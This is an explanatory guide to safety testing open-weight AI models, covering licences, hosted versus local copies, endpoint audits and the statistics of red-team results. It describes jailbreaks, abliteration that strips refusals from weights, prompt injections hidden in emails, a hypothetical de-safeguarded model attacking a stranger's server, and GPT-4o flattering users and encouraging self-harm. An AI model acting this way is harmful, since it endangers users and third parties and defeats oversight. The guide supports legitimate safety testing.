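# Safety testing of open-weight AI models on one's own hardware: permission, scope and disclosure

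## Who controls a model and who can permit a test

Safety testers try to find out what harm an AI model can do and how much effort it takes to make the model do it. A tester may ask for weapon instructions, try to argue the model out of a refusal, or give it a web browser and watch which sites it visits. Much of this testing is done on hosted models, which someone else runs and the tester uses through an app or an API (a channel by which one program sends requests to another). Testers can also use open-weight models, which *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) defines as models whose parameters the public can download. The paper adds that calling these models "open source" mostly overstates how open they are, because developers seldom release the training data or training pipeline along with the parameters. A tester who downloads an open-weight model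 can run and change it on their own machine or a rented one.

Gemma 4, a family of models that Google released in April 2026, can be used through Google's API or downloaded, and the rules differ. A hobbyist, Dawid_M, asked on Google's developer forum what the terms allowed with an API key from AI Studio, Google's website for developers (*GEMMA API. Important question*). The reply, written in the company's voice, said that Google's API terms and prohibited use policy applied because the user was calling the API "rather than downloading the raw weights to host yourself". Google licensed the downloadable weights under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and said in its release announcement, *Gemma 4* (2026), that people who download them could build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service".

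Google's documents are consistent with the forum reply, which is not itself a contract. Google's *Run Gemma with the Gemini API* describes the API as hosted access for people who would rather not set up a local instance, and the page's Indonesian edition, *Menjalankan Gemma dengan Gemini API*, lists two Gemma 4 models among those available. Anyone who used the API had to accept Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, and the May 2024 version prohibited bypassing the service's safety features. This split between the rules for hosted and downloaded models is fairly new. Google released earlier Gemma models under its own licence, the *Gemma Terms of Use*, which included a prohibited use policy that also applied to people who ran the downloaded weights.

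### What a tester runs, and what a test does

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) explains in lay terms that the weights file specifies, for example, that matrix number 5 in layer 3 should contain the values 0.1, 1.2 and so on, for billions of values. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* describes a finished model as two files, a small one that sets out the architecture and a much larger one that contains the weights. To run a language model, a program loads both files into memory, converts the user's text into numbers, passes those through the layers, and uses the result to pick the next fragment of text. It then repeats the calculation for each following fragment.

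None of this needs the developer's help, but it does need a big enough machine. Gemma 4 comes in four sizes, from 2 billion to 31 billion parameters. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing*, the small ones run on a phone, while the large ones are for workstations and servers. At one byte per parameter, the largest needs about 31 gigabytes of memory just to load.

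In the simplest safety test, the tester sends a model a list of inputs, collects the outputs, and has a person or another model judge how many are harmful. This tests the model's safeguards, meaning anything meant to stop harmful use, whether trained into the weights or added around them, such as a filter that reads each prompt. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards should have stopped.

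Testing a model only by sending it prompts gives a lower bound on the worst it can do, because even if a thousand prompts draw no dangerous answer, the next one might. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers of open-weight models to test by tampering too, because strangers will tamper after release and because a tampered model gives a tighter estimate of the upper bound. The tester can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, or edit the weights directly so that it stops refusing harmful requests, which is called abliteration. Another kind of test gives the model tools, such as a command line or a browser, and scores what it does instead of what it writes. This difference matters a lot for permission because a model with a network connection can reach other people's computers, while harmful text stays on the tester's disk until someone moves it.

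### Rights, possession, control and responsibility

People who say that Google owns Gemma may mean that Google holds legal rights in the weights, has the file, runs the computer the model is on, or is responsible for the model's output. The company behind a closed service has the rights, the file and the computer, so the ambiguity of "owns" does little harm. When a company publishes the weights, it can still hold the rights while other people have the file and run it on their own computers.

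Developers' legal rights over weights are less certain than their licences imply. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are probably not copyrightable in the United States. Copyright there requires a human author, and although developers choose the data and the training method, an automated process sets the individual numbers. Weights are also functional, and the US statute excludes procedures and methods of operation from copyright. Courts do protect object code, the ones and zeros of a compiled program, even though nobody writes it by hand. Henderson and Lemley distinguish it from weights because object code translates something a programmer wrote and weights do not.

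Henderson and Lemley doubt that a developer could claim the weights as a compilation of the training data. Most developers scraped that data from other people, and the United States has no separate right in databases. The European Union does have one, and Wolters Kluwer's title raises the question of whether it covers weights. The software that runs the model is a better candidate for copyright than the weights are. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats weights as trade secrets, which makes sense for a company that keeps them on its own servers but very little sense for one that has posted them on a public website.

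No court has yet ruled on this point. The uncertainty matters a good deal where a licence forbids something, but it hardly matters to a tester under a permissive licence, which grants whatever right there is to grant.

A copy of a model on a tester's disk stays there whatever the developer later decides. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After an update of GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over 3 million times a month. Henderson and Lemley recount that Meta tried to withdraw its first Llama model by sending copyright takedown requests to unofficial repositories, but gave up as copies multiplied and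 recipients began to contest the requests. Wide distribution also complicates coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can reduce a flaw's harm before telling the public, on an agreed timetable. With weights already on thousands of disks, it is much less clear who those people are.

Whoever runs the computer hosting a model can log prompts, filter them before they reach the model, and close accounts. Google says in its help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it uses automated systems and human review to detect misuse, including attempts to bypass its safety protections. When a tester runs a local copy, the tester has these controls instead. Casper and colleagues point out that a user can switch off any filter outside the model, and that the developer generally cannot see how people use the model.

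Henderson and Lemley show that the way a model's terms are enforced depends on who controls the model. A host can ban a user who breaks the terms, but a developer who has published the weights has to detect the misuse and then go to court. Writing in 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer who had gone to court over its responsible-use terms.

The tester is usually responsible for a model's outputs, wherever the model runs. In its 2024 API terms, Google disclaimed ownership of generated content and left the user responsible for its use. Together AI, which runs open-weight models for paying customers, also makes users responsible for their outputs. OpenAI goes further and assigns the user whatever rights it has in an output, but Henderson and Lemley consider those rights nearly worthless because the US Copyright Office does not recognize an author in purely machine-made text. These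 clauses apply between the company and the user and do not determine who is responsible to a third person harmed by an output. Casper and colleagues warn that accountability gets harder to trace as a model goes through several rounds of modification and redistribution.

### Where the model runs

Developers and hosts set out their rules in licences and terms of service. A licence states the conditions under which a developer lets others copy, run, modify and share the weights. Terms of service are the contract between a user and the company that runs a hosted model. Either can contain an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a study of 30 developers' policies, reports that open-weight developers increasingly put their restrictions into licences, while closed developers often rely on terms of service. A tester who needs more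 freedom than ordinary users have can ask the host for an access agreement, a separate contract that gives a named person or team that freedom and usually imposes duties on them.

| Arrangement | Who has the weights | Who runs the computer | Who can permit or forbid the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local copy on the tester's own hardware | The tester | The tester, or the tester's employer | The developer, through the licence; whoever owns the machine |
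| Local copy on rented hardware | The tester | The tester, on a cloud provider's machine | The developer, through the licence; the cloud provider, through its acceptable use policy |
| Open-weight model on a third-party host | The host, and anyone who downloads them | The host | The host, through its terms of service; the developer, through the model's own terms |
| Developer's closed service | The developer | The developer | The developer, through terms of service or an access agreement |

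Gemma 4 is an open-weight model, but when it runs on AI Studio, it belongs in the last row for purposes of permission because Google runs the computer. A tester who finds Google's terms too restrictive can download the same model and run it themselves, which isn't possible when a developer has kept the weights.

Someone who tests a model on rented hardware is also subject to the provider's rules. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, forbids using its machines for illegal activity or to violate other people's rights. In *Vulnerability Reporting*, AWS welcomes penetration tests (trial break-ins) by customers against their own AWS infrastructure, without prior approval, for a list of services. This permission concerns server security and does not address whether a customer may elicit harmful text from a model running on a server.

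A third-party host adds its own rules to the developer's, and the combined list is sometimes long. For one hosted model, the chip maker NVIDIA lists its trial terms for the service and its own open model licence for the model. It also lists Apache 2.0, the Gemma terms and the Gemma prohibited use policy as further information.

Together AI, which has Gemma 4 in its model library, requires users in its terms of May 2026 to obey each model's terms as well as its own. If the two conflict, the model's terms prevail. Together AI also forbids users to test the vulnerability of its service without proper authorisation. Gemma 4's permissive Apache 2.0 licence probably does not override this ban, because it grants rights in the licensed work and does not cover Together AI's computers, so the two do not conflict.

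### Licence, computer and law

Permission to test can mean permission under a licence, permission to use a computer, or permission in law. The developer grants the licence, which covers the weights. Permission to use a computer, usually called authorisation, comes from whoever is entitled to give it for that machine, and it covers a stated act on a stated system. Permission in law comes from legislatures and courts, and no company can waive a criminal statute on the public's behalf. A company can offer a safe harbour, which is an advance promise not to punish research that meets stated conditions. The company can promise not to sue the tester or suspend their account, but the promise binds only that company, not prosecutors or other companies.

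Suppose a researcher downloads Gemma 4, edits the weights so that it no longer refuses, and gives it a command line to test whether it will break into a server. Apache 2.0 lets her modify and run the weights. She rents one machine from AWS to run the model and another as the target, and AWS allows the test if both are on its list of permitted services. But then the model starts attacking a stranger's server. Neither Google's licence nor AWS's permission covers this, because the stranger gave no authorisation and computer-misuse law protects that server regardless of who built the model. This is a good reason to write down the scope beforehand, including which systems, behaviours, methods and dates the test covers and when it stops, and then to build the test so that the model cannot leave that scope.

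Staying within the law would not be enough either. Suppose she drops the break-in and instead uses AI Studio to try to talk the hosted Gemma 4 past its safety filters, without targeting or harming anyone. She may well be breaking no statute, and the weights are the same ones she was free to edit at home. But Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* bars circumventing safety filters, and Google can detect the attempt and act on it. Google says it may make exceptions on scientific grounds. A written exception would give her Google's permission to test the hosted model, but it would not cover the stranger's server.

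## Choosing between a local copy and the hosted service

A local copy suits a test of the weights themselves, which anyone can download and run without a filter. To find out what a service's customers can get out of it, the tester has to test that service directly, because the host adds software and settings that the tester cannot see.

### What each route allows

With a local copy, a tester can keep the weights file, record the software versions and settings, and run the same test again a year later. A hosted model may change without a change of name or be withdrawn, as Claude Fable 5 was. Even local tests don't repeat exactly by default, because servers process requests in batches and the rounding depends on the batch. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites an experiment in which the open-weight model Qwen3 235B gave 80 different answers in 1,000 tries with random sampling switched off.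 A local tester can avoid this by running requests one at a time with deterministic software. TokenRhythm Technologies (2026) did this in *API-TAIL* when it used local models to score text, and repeated runs matched to the last bit.

Only a local copy lets the tester read a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes in each layer while it processes a prompt. The tester can also fine-tune or abliterate the copy without asking anyone. Most hosted services return little besides text, though some add the probabilities of the most likely next tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) requested these probabilities through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 hosts. They got them from 23% of the endpoints (addresses at which one host serves one model) they could reach.

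A local copy also keeps a confidential set of biology questions on the tester's machine, out of a host's logs.

The hosted service needs no hardware, whereas *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) used two 80-gigabyte graphics processors to run the largest Gemma 4. Only the hosted service lets testers observe the filters and monitoring that customers meet. They can test it to see, for example, whether it blocks a prompt before it reaches the model or suspends an account after the tenth attempt, although the host's terms may forbid these tests.

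### Why one model behaves differently in two places

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) defines a hosted open-weight service by its model version, provider, protocol, context handling, price, speed, reliability and time of measurement. Only the version describes the model itself. Most of the differences that matter for safety arise as the host's software processes a request.

The software first wraps the user's message in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates one speaker's turn from the next. The model learned one pattern in training and may respond differently to another. *AgentProv* (2026) checks whether a host uses the official template by comparing the input token count the host reports with the count that template would produce. It scanned 75 open-weight endpoints on OpenRouter. According to Parikh, 44% departed from the official template, some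 because the host had inserted a system prompt.

A system prompt is a set of instructions placed before the user's message. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* reports in its title that these instructions affect how readily a model refuses in general more than how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones. A service with a cautious system prompt may therefore refuse more of a tester's harmful prompts without being any better at recognising them. Customers often can't see the system prompt. Parikh was billed for 1,247 input tokens after sending a one-line question to Grok 4.7 through OpenRouter, and for 12 after sending the same question to GPT-4o.

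The model then runs at whatever precision the host has chosen. Developers commonly publish weights as 16-bit numbers, and a host can round them to 8 or 4 bits, which is called quantisation. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory that the largest Gemma 4 needs from about 62 gigabytes to about 16. Rounding also changes the result of each calculation slightly. When two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, this can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer continues from a different token.

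Next the software picks a token from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely token. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) varied the temperature and random seed on four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and classed 6.7% to 12.0% of prompts as highly unstable, depending on the model. If a tester runs one of these prompts only once, whether the model refuses or answers is partly luck. Whether a model reasons before it replies also depends on the host. Parikh tested 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The model reasoned on nearly every call at 11 of them, never at three, and on 38% of calls at one.

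The host's filters, which a local copy lacks, may also block the prompt or the answer.

A hosted service can change overnight. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and tracked the probabilities of the reply's first token. They found 37 likely changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. Their method doesn't distinguish new weights from new software or new chips, but any of these makes it harder for a tester to compare results from March with results from June.

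### Whether hosts serve the published weights

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a statistical test to check whether hosted models match their published weights. In summer 2024 they tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served four of Meta's Llama models. In the main test, they asked each endpoint to continue 25 Wikipedia passages in five languages and collected about ten continuations per passage. They did the same with Meta's published weights, run locally at full precision and at 16 bits. Their test compares the texts character by character. An endpoint fails if its continuations differ from the local ones by more than the local ones differ among themselves, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. They counted a failure only if the endpoint failed against both precisions.

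Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and the output of its Llama 3 8B was about as far from that of Meta's weights as that of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Azure, DeepInfra and Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI. In simulations with altered models, the test caught the alteration about three times in four (median power 77.4%), so some of the 20 endpoints that passed may have differed too.

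Parikh's audit of October 2026 is newer and larger. He put 96 questions such as "Name a bird" to each of 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, four times each, and compared the one-word answers with profiles of 94 models. The answers from 92 endpoints best matched the model that the host claimed to serve. One host sold an endpoint as Llama 4 Maverick, but Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 models as a match for its answers, and Gemma 4 ranked first. The model also gave its name as Gemma 4 in two of three tries, and the token counts that the host billed were exactly those of Gemma 4. The host told Parikh that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. By 20 October OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint. The answers from a second mismatched endpoint, listed as Kimi K2.5, fit that model with its reasoning turned off. The other two mismatches remain unexplained.

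The two studies measured different things, so the fall from 11 in 31 to 4 in 96 doesn't show that hosts became more faithful. Gao and colleagues looked for any difference in the text, whereas Parikh asked which known model was nearest. When Parikh compared endpoints with other hosts of the same model, 22 of the 96 differed detectably. He also built his profiles from hosted models, so a match shows only that a host serves roughly what other hosts serve, which may differ from the developer's file.

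*API-TAIL* again uses local weights as the reference. TokenRhythm argues that a fair test must allow for an honest host using its own temperature, penalties or system prompt. The method runs the published weights locally and scores how unlikely each hosted answer is under those weights. It then adjusts for temperature and counts the answers that remain very unlikely. On 26 endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When TokenRhythm simulated a host that answered 10% of requests with a cheaper model, the method detected the swap from 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. A version of the test by Gao and colleagues, loosened to tolerate the same honest variation, never caught the main substitutes at that rate. In one setting, *API-TAIL* failed completely to detect the previous Qwen release.

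TokenRhythm had to presume that its 26 endpoints were honest, based on their documentation and a short probe. It excluded ten others because they used 4-bit weights, added their own system prompts or ignored the requested temperature. These practices aren't necessarily dishonest, but each could change a safety score.

These two audits and the 2024 one did not measure refusals. A filter that reacts only to weapon requests would not change answers about birds or Wikipedia passages, so an endpoint could pass all three tests and still refuse far more than a local copy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did include harmful prompts when it applied the 2024 test to resellers of models such as GPT-5. It warns that a pass covers only the samples tested and does not certify the service.

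### A government test on downloaded weights

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, evaluates open-weight models on its own servers. To test GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on cloud servers with Z.ai's recommended settings (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). It chose the 8-bit version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users. To check the set-up, it reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. CAISI (2026) had run DeepSeek V4 Pro in much the same way for an evaluation released in May, but tested only that model's capabilities.

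CAISI measured GLM-5.2's capabilities, resistance to hijacking and safeguards. To test resistance to hijacking, it hid instructions in emails, calendar events and documents to see whether the model would carry out an attacker's task. None of 31 public attacks succeeded. To test safeguards, CAISI sent 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a plainly malicious purpose, and repeated them with public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both with and without the jailbreaks. It never refused when given ten tasks, without malicious wording, that involved building working exploits for known software flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did.

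CAISI ran all of these tests on the downloaded weights and didn't query Z.ai's API. It warns that results there may differ, especially for security and safeguards. For example, Z.ai may run a filter that blocks exploit work or a system prompt that makes hijacking easier. Citing the assessment as a test of Z.ai's app would therefore be a mistake.

CAISI tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models with their outside filters on, as the public gets them, and GLM-5.2 with none, as someone running it at home would get it. This is a sensible comparison of what people can obtain, but the gap in biology answers reflects filters as well as training, and the assessment doesn't separate the two. CAISI also didn't test an abliterated copy, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on misuse.

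### Twelve in 200 and two in 200

Suppose a tester sends 200 independently chosen prompts to a local copy and judges 12 of the answers harmful. The observed rate is 6%, but another 200 prompts of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different count. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If 12 of 200 answers (6%) are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%. If none are harmful, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (a one-sided 95% bound), because at that rate 200 prompts would produce no harmful answers about one time in twenty.

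Now the tester sends another 200 prompts from the same pool to the hosted version and gets two harmful answers. That is 1%, with an interval of about 0.3% to 3.6%. The two intervals just overlap, but the right thing to look at is the difference, which is 5 percentage points with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 9.3. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. (If the tester had used the same 200 prompts in both places, the analysis should compare the answers prompt by prompt.)

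The tester may conclude that the service gave fewer harmful answers to this kind of prompt, with these settings, on that day. The hosted result doesn't lower the 6% rate for the weights, and anyone who downloads them gets a model with that rate, or a worse one after tampering. It would also be wrong to tell the service's customers that they face a 6% rate. The tester can't conclude that the host swapped the weights, since a filter, a system prompt or a lower temperature could each produce the same gap. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026), which measured accuracy across hosts, does not attribute differences to any one cause for this reason.

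Detailed records help explain a gap between local and hosted results. For hosted models, *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* recorded the model identifier, the token counts, the reason each answer ended and any block by the provider. If the provider blocked many of the prompts, a filter probably explains much of the gap. If the model itself refused them, the tester can add a cautious system prompt to the local copy, match the temperature, and see whether the 6% falls. The test software can also distort the results. A token limit that is too low can cut a reasoning model off before it answers, and a careless script will count the empty reply as harmless.

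### What a clean result establishes

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses, for example that the model's harm rate is p and that it is half of p. The odds on the higher rate should then be multiplied by

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

after n independent prompts with no harmful answer. For 200 clean prompts and a rate of 1%, this comes to 0.37, so the odds fall to a little over a third of what they were. For a rate of 0.1% it is 0.90, which is hardly any evidence at all. The table gives the chance that a model passes in spite of its harm rate, with Kaur's figures in the last column.

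| True harm rate | Chance that 200 prompts all come back clean | Prompts needed to bring that chance to about 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 82% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 98% | 29,956 |

Testers can learn something useful about common failures from a few hundred prompts, but almost nothing about rare ones. Kaur concludes that when a failure would be catastrophic at a rate of one in 100,000, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

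The arithmetic is sound, and Kaur notes that the underlying bound dates from 1983, but one of the paper's more striking claims is weaker than it looks. Kaur calculates that at a harm rate of 1%, a run of 520 prompts with no harmful answers carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one. But a model with a 1% rate should produce about five harmful answers in 520, so a run with only one also suggests a lower rate, as Kaur acknowledges later. Both results are therefore reassuring about the rate, although a single harmful answer still proves that the model can produce it.

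These figures are valid only if the prompts are independent, which they often are not. If a tester writes 20 templates and makes ten variants of each, answers to variants of the same template tend to agree. With a modest correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, so 200 prompts provide about as much information as 105 independent ones. By this reckoning, a hundred attempts by one expert, each adapted to the last reply, count as a single trial.

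Even a large independent sample supports conclusions only about similar prompts. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real conversations and found them clearly different, although the conversations were ordinary use and may not be representative of real attackers. A model may also have learned to refuse a particular wording. If it refuses a request in English but grants it in another language or as role-play, a clean score on the English version shows only that the model refuses that wording.

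A clean result is also weak evidence of safety if the test would have missed a dangerous model. Kaur therefore asks for a positive control, a model known to have the harmful capability, so that the tester can measure how often the method succeeds. Someone who holds the weights could fine-tune or abliterate a second copy, confirm that it gives harmful answers, and run the same prompts and the same judge on it. If the judge passes that copy as well, the original's clean score is not evidence that it is safe. A tester on a hosted service usually can't alter the host's model and has to use a different model as the control.

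## Checking the licence of downloaded weights

A tester who runs a model on their own machine has no hosting provider's terms to follow, but the weights still come with a licence, and licences can differ within one family of models. Google forbids Gemma 3 users from trying to bypass its safety filters, while Gemma 4's licence has no such rule. The tester therefore needs to check the licence for the exact weights they downloaded.

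### Finding the terms that apply

A licence check starts with identifying the downloaded file. Hugging Face stores models in repositories, which are folders with a version history, and developers often spread one model over several. Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released in August 2026, has one repository for the full weights, another for quantised copies and a third for a small helper model that speeds up generation. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) includes instructions for an AI agent to set up a local copy and record the repository, revision (one saved state of the repository), filenames and quantisation. A human tester should record the same details, because they establish which licence file came with the weights.

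The version number matters too. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* has no clause on bypassing safeguards, but Meta's *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2 does, so a jailbreak experiment that complies with the first policy can breach the second.

The next step is to find out whether the model derives from another. Google counted over 100,000 community variants of Gemma on the day it announced Gemma 4, so those variants descend from versions under the older terms. Someone who fine-tunes a model and uploads the result can't grant rights that the original developer kept. Google applies the older Gemma terms no matter where a user got the weights, and Meta requires anyone who passes on Llama 4 to include its licence.

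Some uploaders make it easy to trace the base model's terms. *Bode Acceptable Use Policy* states that Bode is a fine-tuned Llama 2 and adopts Meta's policy for it. Meta's terms also apply to DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B, but they are easier to miss because DeepSeek released this fine-tune of Llama 3.3 under the permissive MIT licence. Uploaders can also remove policy files. In *Delete USAGE_POLICY*, the Hugging Face user Kenan023214 removed OpenAI's usage policy for its open-weight model gpt-oss-20b from a repository. Anyone who downloads that copy and reads only its files won't know that OpenAI attached a policy.

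The next step is to read the licence and every document it incorporates, which means makes part of the contract by naming it. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) grants a broad right to use and modify the weights. The restrictions on use are in a separate document, Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which the licence incorporates in a single sentence, so a tester who skims the licence might miss them. A model card, which describes a model and its intended uses, is generally not part of the contract. Kevin Klyman points out in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that licences rarely refer to model cards, so a use is not prohibited just because a card calls it out of scope.

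It helps to save a dated copy of every licence and policy document, because developers can change them. Google reserves the right to update its *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), and Meta refers Llama 4 users to the most recent copy of its policy online. It is unclear whether a later change would bind someone who already had the weights, but a dated copy at least shows what the rules were on the day of the test. Developers also correct mistakes in these documents. The policy file for gpt-oss-20b named the larger gpt-oss-120b until dkundel-openai and Enes corrected it in *Update the model name in USAGE_POLICY*.

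Once testers have the right documents, they should check for any ban on bypassing safeguards, which may appear under a heading about illegal use. They should also check the clauses on outputs, because a ban on generating malware can apply to a test that doesn't bypass any safeguards.

Redistribution clauses matter once anyone outside the team gets access. Google counts remote access through an API as distribution, so a lab that lets an outside partner query its abliterated Gemma 3 has distributed it. Both Meta and Google may end the licence after a breach, and the user must then delete the weights. Google also requires the user to delete modified copies and models trained on Gemma's outputs to imitate it, so one forbidden experiment could force a team to delete all the Gemma models it has fine-tuned.

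### Restrictive and permissive licences

Klyman counted 127 distinct restrictions across the 30 developers' policies in the 2024 study. The twelve developers that published the weights of their main models forbade more uses on average than the developers of closed models (24.5 against 20). Klyman suggests one reason is that a developer that can't enforce a ban against individual users loses little by adding it. Other developers published models with no policy. Some of them intended the models for research and, according to Klyman, left restrictions out because these could deter people from attacking a model to find its flaws.

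Two of the largest companies have since dropped use restrictions from new open-weight models. Google said it chose Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4 because developers already understood the licence's terms for modification and reuse. Meta, which had used its own licence for Llama, released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 in August 2026. Both companies' older models keep their existing terms.

Apache 2.0 lets people copy and modify the licensed work for any purpose. Its conditions, such as keeping notices and marking changed files, mainly apply to redistribution. Because it contains nothing about safeguards or outputs, a tester can jailbreak, fine-tune or abliterate the model without breaching the licence. The copyright licence is irrevocable, but anyone who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent loses the patent licence. The MIT licence is shorter and has no use restrictions either.

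A developer can still publish a separate usage policy alongside a permissive licence. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) names both Apache 2.0 and a gpt-oss usage policy. The *Usage Policy* for gpt-oss-20b is two sentences long, one about OpenAI's aims and one in which users "agree to comply with all applicable law". On a help page, OpenAI describes use under Apache 2.0 as subject to this policy.

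The policy probably doesn't bind anyone. The standard text of Apache 2.0 doesn't incorporate it, so OpenAI would have to show that people accepted a second contract by using the model. Even a binding policy would add little, because the law applies to users anyway. At most, OpenAI would gain a contract claim against someone who had already broken the law. A tester who lawfully jailbreaks gpt-oss at home complies with the policy. A longer policy would be a bigger problem, and not only for testers, because open-source licences by definition cannot restrict use, as Klyman notes.

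Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has moved away from standard licences. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence, with an added requirement that companies above a certain size display the model's name in their products (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). Its *Kimi K3 License* (2026) is a custom licence that expressly covers weights and parameters. This removes the doubt about whether weights are covered under the ordinary MIT text, which refers only to software and documentation. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* reports that companies with annual revenue above $20 million need a separate agreement before they resell K3 as a cloud service. This requirement doesn't affect someone who tests a copy on their own machine.

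Other developers have changed licences between releases. DeepSeek's licence had use restrictions when Klyman wrote about it in April 2024, but DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025. Alibaba restricted how companies with over 100 million users could use Qwen-VL, then released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0. Mistral has used Apache 2.0 for some models and a non-commercial research licence for others, such as Mistral Large 2. A consultant who tests Mistral Large 2 for a fee may breach the research licence, however mild the prompts. Because licences change, the table names particular releases, and anyone who tests a newer one should read its licence file.

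| Model | Licence | What the terms mean for safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Meta's community licence and acceptable use policy | Forbids bypassing or removing safety measures, and creating malware |
| Gemma 3 and earlier | Google's Gemma terms and prohibited use policy | Forbids attempts to bypass safety filters, and driving the model to break the policy |
| Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer, Qwen3, Mixtral 8x7B | Apache 2.0 | No restriction |
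| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | Apache 2.0 and a short usage policy | No restriction beyond obeying the law |
| DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5 | MIT | No restriction |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI's own licence | The reported restriction concerns large cloud resellers |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral's research licence | Allows research, but only for non-commercial purposes |

### The Llama 4 clause in three tests

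Meta's policy for Llama 4 forbids users to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", to help others do so, or to enable functions that Meta has disabled. The policy has no exception for research.

The clause appears in a list under the heading "Violate the law or others' rights". Testers could therefore argue that the list gives examples of unlawful conduct and does not cover lawful research on a private copy. Meta could reply that it treats the listed acts as violations whether or not they are illegal. Meta's reading seems stronger, because the clause would add almost nothing if it covered only conduct that was already illegal.

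If a tester sends Llama 4 harmful requests in plain words and counts the refusals, this clause doesn't apply, because the tester bypasses nothing. Other parts of the policy may apply if the model answers. Meta forbids creating malicious code for any purpose, so working malware on the tester's disk looks like a breach even if nobody runs it. The rules on weapons and drugs are less clear. They forbid helping to plan or develop activities that risk death or injury, and a tester who scores an answer and deletes it isn't planning any such activity, but they also include any use of Llama 4 "related to" those subjects. A tester who only wants to know whether the model refuses can reduce the problem by stopping each answer once the model has clearly begun to comply.

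The clause most plainly covers a search for jailbreaks. The tester writes prompts to defeat the model's refusals, which is intentional circumvention on any ordinary reading. Refusals trained into the weights are very probably "safety measures", since a downloaded model may have no other safeguard. A failed search probably counts as well, because Meta forbids any action aimed at circumvention. If the tester uses a second model to write the attacks, a clause that forbids interacting with third-party tools designed to generate unlawful content may also apply.

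The ban also covers fine-tuning the refusals away or abliterating them, because both remove a safety measure. Meta's licence lets users modify Llama 4 and own their modifications, but it also requires every use to comply with the policy, so this general right is a poor defence against a specific ban. The ban applies only to acts done "intentionally", so it doesn't cover a team that fine-tunes the model on medical questions and finds afterwards that it refuses less.

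It is harder to say whether a tester may study a copy that someone else has already abliterated. The tester has removed nothing, but Meta could argue that running the copy enables functions that Meta had disabled.

Under the older Gemma policy, even plain requests may not be allowed. Google forbids users to intentionally drive the model to act against the policy, and asking it for malware seems to do that. Google exempts scientific work from its ban on sexually explicit content but not from its ban on bypassing filters, which makes it harder to argue that Google meant to leave room for safety research in general.

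Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* invites researchers, academic institutions and government agencies to email a detailed request if the Llama licence or policy forbids their use or leaves unclear whether it is allowed. Meta decides case by case, and the FAQ gives no criteria or deadline. A good request would name the model version, the clause and the methods, and explain what will happen to any modified weights, so that any approval covers the test the researcher runs. However, a researcher who is refused can no longer claim that the clause was unclear.

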